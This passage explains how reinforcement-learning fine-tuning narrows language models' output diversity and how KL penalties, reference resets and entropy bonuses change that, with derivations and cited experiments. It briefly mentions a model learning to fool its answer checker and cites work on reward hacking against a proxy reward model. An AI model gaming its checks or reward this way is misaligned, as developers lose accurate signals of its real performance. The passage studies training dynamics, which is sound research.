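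### Dividing the reward by the output's probability

Sinha and colleagues propose to cancel the factor by dividing each output's reward by its current probability, which they call inverse probability scaling. Treating the divisor as a constant when taking the gradient, each logit then moves at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i\sum_k r_k.$$

This is zero when $p_i = r_i/\sum_k r_k$, so the model settles at probabilities proportional to reward. If two outputs have equal reward, the more common one now gets the smaller push, and their probabilities converge.

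In the four-output example, the remedy would lower the mean reward from 1 to 0.86, leaving B at 21%, C at 38% and D at 42%. It could reduce the mean reward much further where there are many mediocre outputs, because a thousand outputs with a reward of 0.1 each would together get a hundred times the probability of one output with a reward of 1. Giving valid outputs a reward of 1 and invalid outputs a reward of 0 avoids this problem.

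In practice the exact probability of an outcome is unknown, so the method estimates it by counting how often the outcome appears in a group of samples. Several copies of the same valid answer then share the credit that a single copy would have received. The method therefore needs a way to recognise when two samples give the same answer. If every sample in the group counts as different, all the divisors are equal and the scaling has no effect.

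Sinha and colleagues illustrate the effect on a small grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO, even with an entropy bonus, ended up at the first endpoint almost every time. The scaled version reached both endpoints with similar frequency, but still settled on a few paths to each.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter language model, Gemma 3, on puzzles with a known list of valid answers, keeping a KL penalty towards the pretrained model. The share of valid answers that the trained model could find was:

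| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions that fit some data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are averages over five runs, and the gaps are far larger than the variation between runs. However, the results depend on the settings. The method sets a minimum for the divisor so that very rare answers do not get extreme rewards. With one choice of this minimum, recovery on the causal task was 43.9% with groups of 16 samples, 25.6% with 32 and 42.2% with 64, a pattern that would be hard for a developer to tune for.

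In a drug-design test, the scaled method found 7,371 distinct molecules above a reward threshold of 0.80, while REINVENT, an established method, found 5,695. On a harder task that also restricted the chemical reactions, the scaled method found 1,478 and REINVENT found 1. With only one molecule, REINVENT had failed to find the rewarded region, so the second comparison is evidence of better search more than of variety among known good answers.

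### The same feedback in training on checkable answers

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, find the same feedback in GRPO. GRPO's objective does not depend on how a model divides its probability among correct answers, so a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that varies among a hundred. The sampled updates do depend on this division, because in expectation they change the log ratio of two correct answers in proportion to the difference in their probabilities, as in the derivation above.

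GRPO also divides each reward by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. When 99% of answers are correct, a correct answer's reward is 0.01 above average, and the division raises this to about 0.10. The more common correct answer therefore keeps becoming more likely relative to other correct answers for longer as accuracy approaches 100%. This stops only when every answer in the group is correct, because the rewards then no longer differ.

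Lochab and colleagues also tested a small model in which all the correct answers started equally likely. Whichever answer was over-represented by chance in the early samples came to dominate the model's outputs. They compare this to a Pólya urn, in which drawing a ball of one colour adds more balls of that colour. An answer that becomes much less likely than the others seldom recovers, because it rarely appears in a group of samples.

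Their remedy adds a penalty for unequal probabilities among the correct answers, which in effect gives larger updates to the less likely ones. They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and gave them 64 attempts at each test problem. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt, known as pass@64, was 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points higher than with GRPO. Single-attempt accuracy barely changed for the two larger models but fell by two points for the smallest.

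Lochab and colleagues ran all of these experiments without a KL penalty. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) analyses training with this penalty and finds that diversity among correct answers can still collapse.

The narrowing also spreads from one prompt to others, because one network handles them all. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted distinct answers to questions that a model had not yet solved. The model in training gave fewer distinct answers than the original model, even though it had never received a reward on those questions. Narrowing among correct answers can therefore reduce accuracy too, because the model tries fewer different answers to hard problems.

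### Trading entropy for performance

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the best-known account of this cost. They trained 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, with the KL penalty set to zero. Over 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200. Across these runs, performance on held-out problems followed the curve

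$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. $H$ is the average entropy of the next token, which is not the same as the entropy of whole answers.

$e^{H}$ can be read as the effective number of options per token. Performance then rises in a straight line, by a fixed amount for each option lost. When entropy reaches zero, one option is left and performance can rise no further than $b - a$. Cui and colleagues conclude that models improve by using up entropy and stop improving when none is left. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an approximation of the same curve, but only under special conditions, including a learning rate that shrinks exponentially and an ideal model with a perfect average reward. The curve therefore looks more like a description of one kind of training run than a general law.

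To explain why entropy falls, Cui and colleagues use a covariance like the one that governs a round of reward weighting. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) gives a short derivation. Write $\dot\ell(x)$ for the rate at which $\log p(x)$ changes. Because probabilities always add up to one, $\dot\ell$ averages to zero under the model, and differentiating $-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$ leaves

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\sum_x p(x)\,\dot\ell(x)\log p(x) = -\mathrm{Cov}_p\big(\log p(x),\,\dot\ell(x)\big).$$

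Entropy falls when training mostly raises the probability of outputs that are already common, so that an output's log-probability $\ell$ has a positive covariance with its rate of change $\dot\ell$. Under exact reweighting, outputs with equal reward have the same $\dot\ell$, so differences in probability among them add nothing to this covariance. Under plain gradient ascent, the more common of two such outputs has the larger $\dot\ell$, which makes the covariance more positive and lowers entropy further.

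Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, sort the effects on individual tokens into four cases:

| | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In an incorrect answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Common tokens make up most of any sample, so training on correct answers alone lowers entropy quickly. Hao and colleagues confirmed this and found that training on incorrect answers alone kept entropy high. That fits the earlier observation that filtering, which discards low-scoring samples, lowers entropy faster than GRPO does.

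The table also explains how clipping contributes to entropy collapse. Clipping is a standard safeguard that stops an update once a token's probability has changed by more than about 20%. Rare tokens reach this limit more easily than common ones, so clipping mostly blocks updates to rare tokens in correct answers, which would raise entropy. When Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) raised the upper limit to 28% in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, entropy rose instead of collapsing.

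Cui and colleagues' remedies limit how much training updates the tokens with the highest covariance. According to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training library verl, these methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 percentage points on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 on a 32-billion-parameter one. The ceiling of $b - a$ therefore applies to a particular way of training, and developers can exceed it by changing the method.

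### Does entropy predict performance?

Jin and colleagues tested whether a model must lose entropy to improve. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting value. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that value. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, kept rising and overtook that of a run without the bonus, whose entropy had collapsed. This shows that a model can improve without losing entropy, but it does not refute the curve reported by Cui and colleagues, who claim it only for runs without such interventions.

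They also measured the correlation between entropy and average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The curve implies a strong negative correlation, but only one benchmark, a programming one, showed it, at −0.89. On the other six, the correlation ranged from −0.15 to +0.63. Entropy closely tracked the diversity of responses, and it correlated positively with pass@64 on all five mathematics benchmarks, though only at 0.13 to 0.59.

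Other results conflict outright. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites an experiment in which minimising entropy improved performance, and asks whether entropy directly affects performance at all.

In the broadest comparison so far, *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six objectives on the same 8,000 problems. The objectives ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy. On the smaller model, Clip-Cov, one of Cui and colleagues' methods, finished with some of the lowest entropy and the best average accuracy over five benchmarks, 27.75%. Their other method, KL-Cov, kept more entropy and scored 23.35%. On the larger model, KL-Cov had the best average accuracy, 35.72%.

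An objective called GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. Even so, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 48.6% to 61.0% for the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% for the larger. With 64 attempts per problem, however, the trained models solved fewer problems than the untrained ones (85.6% against 92.8% for the smaller model and 89.6% against 94.8% for the larger), because near-zero entropy made extra attempts less useful.

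Yu and colleagues suggest that a single entropy figure combines useful variety with unwanted uncertainty. Token entropy was higher in failed answers than in successful ones for every model they measured, so some of the fall in entropy during training reflects fewer errors. They also sorted correct solutions by mathematical strategy and estimated the effective number of strategies. Training reduced this number in every model, to between 83.7% and 99.9% of its original value. Models that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, but that pattern is based on five or six models of each size.

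Each configuration ran only once, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on that benchmark, so some of the changes in ranking between model sizes may be noise. The GTPO result is less likely to be noise, because the loss in pass@64 is large and appears at both sizes. Lochab and colleagues' measurements suggest that total entropy is a poor guide to variety among correct answers. Adding a general entropy bonus to GRPO reduced the share of mathematical expressions unique to one correct solution from 0.182 to 0.154, while their own penalty raised it to 0.215.

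The covariance explanation of entropy change has held up better than the claim that entropy predicts accuracy. Yu and colleagues tested the explanation using the full distribution over tokens at successive checkpoints, and it predicted the direction of entropy change in 42 of 44 cases. Hao and colleagues had reported that Cui and colleagues' estimate had a rank correlation of only 0.04 to 0.08 with measured entropy changes, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for their own formula. The two findings are probably compatible, because Yu and colleagues used the actual logit changes, whereas Cui and colleagues' estimate infers them from rewards and treats different prompts as if they had the same entropy.

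## How a penalty toward a fixed reference stops the concentration

Each round of reward weighting adds a fixed amount to the log odds of a better output over a worse one. A KL penalty toward a fixed reference model limits the total increase. This limit follows from the exact solution of the penalised problem, whose full derivation is short.

### The distribution that maximises the penalised reward

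The objective is average reward minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL divergence:

$$J(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x) - \beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

Since $r(x) = \beta\log e^{r(x)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(p) = -\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}.$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator do not add up to one. Call their sum $Z$ and divide each of them by it, which gives a proper distribution:

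$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Writing the denominator as $Z\,p^*(x)$ and taking $Z$ out of the logarithm leaves

$$J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term is the same for every model. The second is zero when $p = p^*$ and negative otherwise, so $p^*$ is the only maximiser. It is the target distribution of penalised training. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference" in a lecture that derives it in much the same way.

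In the blue-and-green example with $\beta = 0.5$, the target is 88.1% blue. Its net gain over the starting model is 0.217, slightly more than the 0.216 for a 90/10 split.

Korbak and colleagues fold the penalty into the reward, which makes it easier to see why the model stops there. The adjusted reward of an output is

$$r'(x) = r(x) - \beta\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)},$$

and it falls as the model produces that output more often than the reference does. At the maximum, all outputs must have the same adjusted reward, since otherwise shifting a little probability from a lower one to a higher one would raise $J$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives $p^*$ from this condition, using a Lagrange multiplier. In the four-output example with $\beta = 0.1$, every answer ends up with an adjusted reward of 0.777. D has a raw reward of 1.0 but has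 become 9.3 times as common as it was, while A has a raw reward of 0 and has become about 2,400 times rarer. If an output's probability approached zero, its adjusted reward would grow without limit, so the target never removes an output completely.

The log odds between two outputs under the target are

$$\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p^*(y)} = \log\frac{p_0(x)}{p_0(y)} + \frac{r(x)-r(y)}{\beta}.$$

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds between two outputs can change by at most a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Outputs with equal rewards keep their starting odds at any positive $\beta$. In principle, the penalty also corrects the drift among equally good answers, but the correction is proportional to $\beta$ and may be too weak to matter in a run of realistic length.

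An output that the reference model never produces keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward. Language models give almost every string some probability, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. If each of a hundred tokens has a probability of 37%, the sequence has a probability of about $e^{-100}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, that sequence would need a reward about 10 points above its competitors' to become common.

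A real network may be unable to represent $p^*$, or may not reach it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee for training that starts at the reference model and follows the exact gradient. The penalty starts at zero and the objective never falls, so $\beta$ times the KL divergence can never exceed the reward gained so far. In the four-output example, this bound allows a divergence of up to 6.65 nats, but complete collapse onto D is a divergence of only $\log 20$, or 3.0 nats, so the bound does not rule out collapse. It also does not restrict the direction of the change, so it applies equally to a model that is learning to fool its answer checker.

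### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for $p^*$ as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence for output $x$, and $p^*$ is the posterior.

Rejection sampling from the reference model can produce exactly the distribution $p^*$. We first subtract a constant from the rewards so that the highest is zero. This doesn't change $p^*$, because the constant cancels when we divide by $Z$. We then draw outputs from the reference model and keep each one with probability $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. In the four-output example at $\beta = 0.1$, this keeps every D, 37% of Cs, 0.7% of Bs and almost no As. It accepts about one draw in nine, and 47% of the accepted draws are D.

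Penalised training aims at the same distribution by another method, variational inference, which adjusts a model until it is as close as possible to a posterior that is hard to compute directly. Because $J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$, the quantity $J(p)/\beta$ is always a lower bound on $\log Z$, and training raises the bound. Korbak and colleagues value this interpretation mainly because it separates deciding what distribution the developer wants from deciding how to approximate it. A training run can therefore fail because the chosen distribution is wrong or because the model approximates it poorly.

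Without the penalty there is no target posterior, and average reward is highest when the model collapses completely. Korbak and colleagues stress that better exploration would not help, because even a model that had tried every possible output would do best by producing only the one with the highest reward. They list earlier reports of lost fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation.

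They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Their evidence is that reward maximisation without a divergence degenerates, while methods that minimise a divergence from a target without reinforcement learning perform comparably to penalised training. The mathematics supports the first point well, but the larger conclusion depends on whether the developer wants samples from $p^*$. Someone who needs ten different jokes could reward the differences between them directly, and the derivation doesn't show that a pretrained model has the right kind of variety. The case for $p^*$ is stronger when the developer only partly trusts the reward, because the reward then counts as evidence of limited strength.

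Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little help in choosing $\beta$. They also mention that in one set of experiments average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, which their account had not yet explained. The formula for $p^*$ produces a square root when the tilt is small. If $V$ is the variance of the reward under the reference model, the gain in reward is about $V/\beta$ and the KL divergence is about $V/2\beta^2$, so the gain is about $\sqrt{2V\cdot\mathrm{KL}}$. Training runs need not follow this path exactly, but it probably explains much of the observation.

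### Fixed and moving references

Stopping after $N$ unpenalised rounds has the same effect as a KL penalty. With $w = e^{\tau r}$, those rounds give a model proportional to $p_0\,e^{N\tau r}$, which is the penalised target $p^*$ with $\beta = 1/(N\tau)$. Each further round lowers this $\beta$ and so weakens the equivalent penalty.

Each of those rounds also gives the exact solution of a penalised problem, in which the reference is the previous round's model and the penalty has strength $1/\tau$. A penalty therefore restrained each round, but its reference moved along with the model.

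Suppose that each round still stays close to the previous model $p_N$, and now also pays a penalty of strength $\beta$ for distance from the original model $p_0$. With $\tau = 1$, the round maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r] - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_N) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0).$$

At the maximum, the adjusted reward must again be the same for every output:

$$r(x) - \log\frac{p(x)}{p_N(x)} - \beta\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} = \text{constant}.$$

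Write the current model as $p_N \propto p_0\,e^{c_N r}$, where $c_N$ measures how strongly it favours reward. Substituting this and collecting the terms in $\log(p/p_0)$ gives

$$(1+\beta)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} = (c_N+1)\,r(x) + \text{constant},$$

so the new model has the same form, with

$$c_{N+1} = \frac{c_N+1}{1+\beta}, \qquad\text{and from } c_0 = 0:\quad c_N = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1-(1+\beta)^{-N}\Big).$$

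Each round adds 1 to the exponent $c$ and then divides the result by $1+\beta$. These operations cancel at $c = 1/\beta$, so the exponent stops growing there. With $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is 10, which corresponds to the ten-round row of the earlier four-output table.

The next table shows the results of applying three versions of the round to that example. The middle version has the same extra penalty of 0.1, but measured from the previous round's model. Each cell gives the exponent, then the entropy in nats.

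| Rounds | No extra penalty | Extra penalty toward previous model | Extra penalty toward original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0; 0.774 | 9.1; 0.801 | 6.1; 0.953 |
| 20 | 20.0; 0.603 | 18.2; 0.636 | 8.5; 0.822 |
| 50 | 50.0; 0.097 | 45.5; 0.138 | 9.9; 0.777 |
| Limit | no limit; 0 | no limit; 0 | 10.0; 0.774 |

Penalising distance from the previous model only slows the collapse. A stronger penalty slows it further, but the exponent still grows by a fixed amount each round and the entropy still falls to zero.

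Moving references are still common because they make training steadier. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018), a general reinforcement learning method, updates a policy and its reference in turn and proves that performance never falls. For a model that emits one output and receives one score, this is because a round that begins at its own reference has no penalty if it changes nothing. Any change it makes must therefore increase the reward by at least as much as the penalty. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyses rounds of this type, where each round's optimum becomes the next round's reference and the penalty strength stays constant.

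A developer can also keep the reference fixed for a long stage and then replace it with the current model. If every stage reaches its optimum, the exponents add, so $k$ stages give an exponent of $k/\beta$. Five stages at $\beta = 0.1$ would give the four-output example an exponent of 50 and an entropy of 0.097. With repeated resets, the exponent therefore has no fixed limit, although the developer decides when each reset happens.

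### Estimating the penalty from samples

Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so training code estimates the KL divergence from the answers that the model has just generated. For each token, the code compares the probability $p$ under the current model with the probability $p_0$ under the reference. The simplest estimate, known as K1, is $\log(p/p_0)$. A popular alternative, K3, is

$$\frac{p_0}{p} - 1 - \log\frac{p_0}{p}.$$

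K1 and K3 both average to the true reverse KL. Suppose the reference splits 50/50 between "blue" and "green" and the trained model splits 60/40. K1 is 0.182 for "blue" and −0.223 for "green", while K3 is 0.016 and 0.027. Weighted by 60/40, each averages 0.020. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and varies much less from sample to sample while the two models are close.

An estimate of the penalty can be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient, because the model's parameters affect both the estimate for a given answer and how often that answer appears. Subtracting the estimate from the reward captures only the change in how often answers appear, while adding it to the training loss, as GRPO does, captures only the change in the estimate for each answer.

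Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out the consequences and tested them by training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics:

| Estimator and placement | Gradient of the reverse KL | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
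| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the reference probability drops out of the gradient and leaves only $\nabla\log p$, whose average is always zero because probabilities add up to one. The term therefore adds noise to the gradient without penalising drift from the reference. The runs that stayed stable performed much like runs with $\beta = 0$.

GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss, where its gradient is that of the forward KL, token by token. This explains why it trains stably, but it also means that the optimum under GRPO's penalty is not $p^*$. In the blue-and-green example with $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum under a forward penalty is 80.9% blue, while $p^*$ is 88.1% blue. The results about exponents apply to K1 in the reward and only loosely to GRPO.

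Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward also gave better models than K3 in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, the relative gains for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside its training domain. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Since the two placements pursue different targets, the same $\beta$ may not restrain the model equally in each, which could explain some of the gap. In both stable settings, smaller values of $\beta$ gave higher scores.

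None of the four settings has a correct gradient when the training samples come from an out-of-date copy of the model, as they often do in large runs that generate and train at the same time. Even so, the two stable settings kept training from becoming unstable in cases where runs without any penalty did.

The estimate covers whole texts, although users may care only about the final answers. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* uses the chain rule for KL divergence to split the total into the divergence between answers and the average divergence between ways of wording each answer. Neither part can be negative, so limiting the total also limits how far the answers can move. But the penalty also applies when a model changes only its phrasing.

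Developers also use the estimate to adjust $\beta$ during training. Lambert describes the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 to keep the KL divergence near a chosen target. After each step, the controller changed $\beta$ by at most 2%, raising it if the estimate was above the target and lowering it if the estimate was below. Runs with different random seeds then finished at a similar distance from the reference. Most current recipes that keep the penalty use a small constant $\beta$ instead.

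### Recipes that reset the reference

The best-known case for resetting the reference comes from NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight consecutive runs on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. They kept a very small penalty, $\beta = 0.0001$, because it slowed the fall in entropy and steadied training. But they found that over a long run the penalty could come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates. So when progress stalled or validation scores fell, they copied the current model into the reference and cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients.

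Extending the first run without a reset caused a sharp drop in performance on programming problems. After a reset, a second run with the same settings continued to improve. Over the whole sequence, Liu and colleagues report gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Those totals are weak evidence for the effect of resets, because later runs also changed the training data, the reward, the number of samples per prompt and the maximum answer length. Even comparing the first two runs doesn't isolate the effect of the new reference, because the reset also restarted the optimiser.

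It is also odd that such a small penalty holds a model back, because by the formula for $p^*$, a reward of 1 for correct answers and a $\beta$ of 0.0001 would let the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of $e^{10{,}000}$. The estimator may explain this. Liu and colleagues used K3 in the loss, where the gradient for each sampled token includes the factor $p_0/p$. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.00001 and the model samples it, that factor is 50,000. Multiplied by $\beta$, it is still 5, which is larger than a typical reward. Rare tokens could therefore produce the sudden KL spikes that Liu and colleagues saw, although they did not test this.

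Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, directly compared resets with a weaker penalty. They derive the other form of the result above, in which $k$ completed stages at strength $\beta$ have the same optimum as a single stage at $\beta/k$. If only the optimum mattered, a developer could lower $\beta$ instead of resetting.

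Their experiments contradict this for one task, summarising Reddit posts. They trained against a learned proxy reward model and judged the results with a separate gold reward model. A run with resets at $\beta = 0.3$ reached about the same proxy reward after 1,200 steps as a run without resets at $\beta = 0.06$, as the theory predicts, but its gold reward was clearly higher. No constant $\beta$ they tried matched the resets. Lowering $\beta$ in steps, to $\beta/2$, $\beta/3$ and so on, helped but also fell short.

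The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won against a reference response, with $\beta$ tuned separately for each method:

| Task | Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| General instructions | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
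| General instructions | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets made a large difference in three of the four summarising experiments. They made little or no difference on general instructions, except with the largest model, where they did worse. Ackermann and colleagues think resets help because long stages settle in regions where small changes to the parameters barely affect the reward, and where the reward model tends to be more accurate. They also point out that a reset keeps the model near the good region it has just found, which a weaker penalty toward the original model does not. In both explanations, the benefit depends on the path that training takes, which the formula for the optimum does not describe.

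Other developers use resets to control the speed of a change they want. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter reasoning and refreshes the reference at regular intervals, because a model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) trains a model to reason in a new language, and introduces the penalty and a new reference late in training, when nearly all the reasoning must be in that language. Removing both together reduced performance substantially, but this experiment cannot show how much the reset contributed.

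### Recipes that drop the penalty

Developers usually drop the penalty so that the model improves faster. GLM-5's developers removed it for this reason, according to Lambert. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, also set $\beta$ to zero when they trained models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. Their 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 21% to 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of such tasks. Lambert, who worked on *Tmax*, reports that a small KL penalty had made breakdowns in training less severe but lowered the reward.

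Those breakdowns were frequent, often occurring after about 300 steps. Ivison and colleagues reduced them by using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer, drawing more samples per task and making the simulated terminals more reliable. They were surprised that fixing the terminals could allow a run that would have failed at 300 steps to train smoothly to 1,000. Noise from unreliable terminals is unrelated to the model's distance from the pretrained model, so a KL penalty would have limited the effects without removing the cause.

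Their training method restrains each update by ignoring tokens whose probability under the model being trained has moved too far from their probability under the model that generated them. Lambert thinks the field is moving in this direction because long tasks with many tool calls make drift from the sampling model the more urgent problem. But the sampling model is only a slightly older copy of the current one, so such methods limit how far the model moves in each step without limiting how far it moves in total.

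That may be acceptable in a run that ends after a few hundred or thousand steps. Lambert shows an unpenalised run of about a million episodes on a 7-billion-parameter model, in which the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated without growing uncontrollably. He also cites evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty, because it learns from the model's own samples.

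### Why an entropy bonus is a different remedy

An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H(p)$ to the average reward, which seems a more direct cure for falling entropy. It is a KL penalty with a different reference. If there are $M$ possible outputs and $u$ is the uniform distribution over them, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \log M - H(p),$$

so raising entropy and staying close to uniform are the same thing. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) accordingly treats entropy-regularised reinforcement learning as a special case of the KL-regularised kind. Putting $u$ in place of $p_0$ in the formula for the optimum gives $p(x) \propto e^{r(x)/\alpha}$.

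An entropy bonus also stops the concentration, because it pulls the model toward the uniform distribution, which stays the same in every round. But the uniform distribution contains no information about the pretrained model. If each round stays close to the previous one and receives a bonus of strength $\alpha$, the reward exponent approaches $1/\alpha$ as before, but the exponent on $p_0$ shrinks to $(1+\alpha)^{-N}$ after $N$ rounds. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the exponent on $p_0$ is 0.39 after ten rounds and 0.009 after fifty.

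In the four-output example, the uniform reference does no harm. The target at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 73% D and 27% C, which has a higher average reward than the KL target because C no longer benefits from its higher probability under the original model. With real text, however, a uniform reference can leave almost all the probability on bad answers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ different ten-token strings. Suppose a million of them are good answers with a reward of 1 and all the others earn 0. At $\alpha = 0.1$ each good string is 22,000 times as likely as each bad one, but there are so many bad ones that the good answers together have a probability of only about $2\times10^{-37}$. With a KL penalty of the same strength and a reference model that is right 10% of the time, the target would be right 99.96% of the time.

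Developers avoid this outcome by using tiny bonuses and stopping long before the model reaches the target, which makes the coefficient hard to set. Liu and colleagues compared a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below a chosen level, wider clipping, and their small KL penalty, and found that all three slowed the fall in entropy. They chose clipping and the penalty because the bonus added another sensitive setting that needed careful calibration.

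Splitting the KL penalty into its two parts shows what the bonus lacks:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0) = \beta H(p) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_p[\log p_0(x)].$$

The first part is an entropy bonus of strength $\beta$. The second rewards outputs that are likely under the reference model, so the extra entropy is spread over plausible text.

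## How penalty strength trades reward against diversity

A KL penalty toward a fixed reference stops the concentration at an exponent of $1/\beta$. The penalty strength $\beta$ therefore determines how much variety remains at the optimum and how much reward is lost to keep it. Both follow from the target distribution in a few lines.

### The trade-off curve

Write $c$ for $1/\beta$, so that the target is $p_c(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{c\,r(x)}$, and let $m(c)$ be its mean reward. Raising $c$ by a small amount $\delta$ multiplies each output's probability by about $1+\delta\,(r(x)-m)$. The mean reward then rises by $\delta\sum_x p_c(x)\,(r(x)-m)\,r(x)$, and that sum is the variance of the reward:

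$$\frac{dm}{dc} = \mathrm{Var}_{p_c}(r).$$

The KL divergence from the reference model is the average of $\log(p_c/p_0) = c\,r(x) - \log Z(c)$, which is $c\,m(c) - \log Z(c)$. The derivative of $\log Z(c)$ is $m(c)$, so two terms cancel and leave

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}}{dc} = c\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_c}(r), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}}{dm} = c = \frac1\beta.$$

At penalty strength $\beta$, each further unit of reward costs $1/\beta$ nats of divergence. In the four-output example, where the answers start at 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% and earn 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the curve looks like this:

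| $1/\beta$ | Mean reward | Reward variance | KL (nats) | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.335 | 0.134 | 0 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.477 | 0.145 | 0.07 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.615 | 0.127 | 0.28 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.853 | 0.040 | 1.04 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.939 | 0.006 | 1.62 | 52% |
| 20 | 0.971 | 0.002 | 2.08 | 41% |
| 50 | 0.998 | 0.0002 | 2.88 | 4% |

Moving from the reference model to $1/\beta = 1$ raises the mean reward by 0.14 and lowers entropy by 0.07 nats. Increasing $1/\beta$ from 10 to 50 raises the mean reward by only 0.06 and lowers entropy by 1.25 nats, about 40 times as much entropy lost per unit of reward gained.

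No training method can achieve a higher mean reward than this curve at the same KL divergence. A model that did would score higher on the penalised objective than the target, which is impossible because the target maximises that objective. Real runs can easily fall below the curve, since they may move away from the reference in ways that don't increase reward.

KL divergence can grow while the answers become more varied, so it does not measure lost variety. In the example, this happens over the first 0.28 nats, as A loses its early lead. The effect of a given $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the reward. Reward and $\beta$ enter the target only through the ratio $r/\beta$, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

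### What a weak penalty asks for

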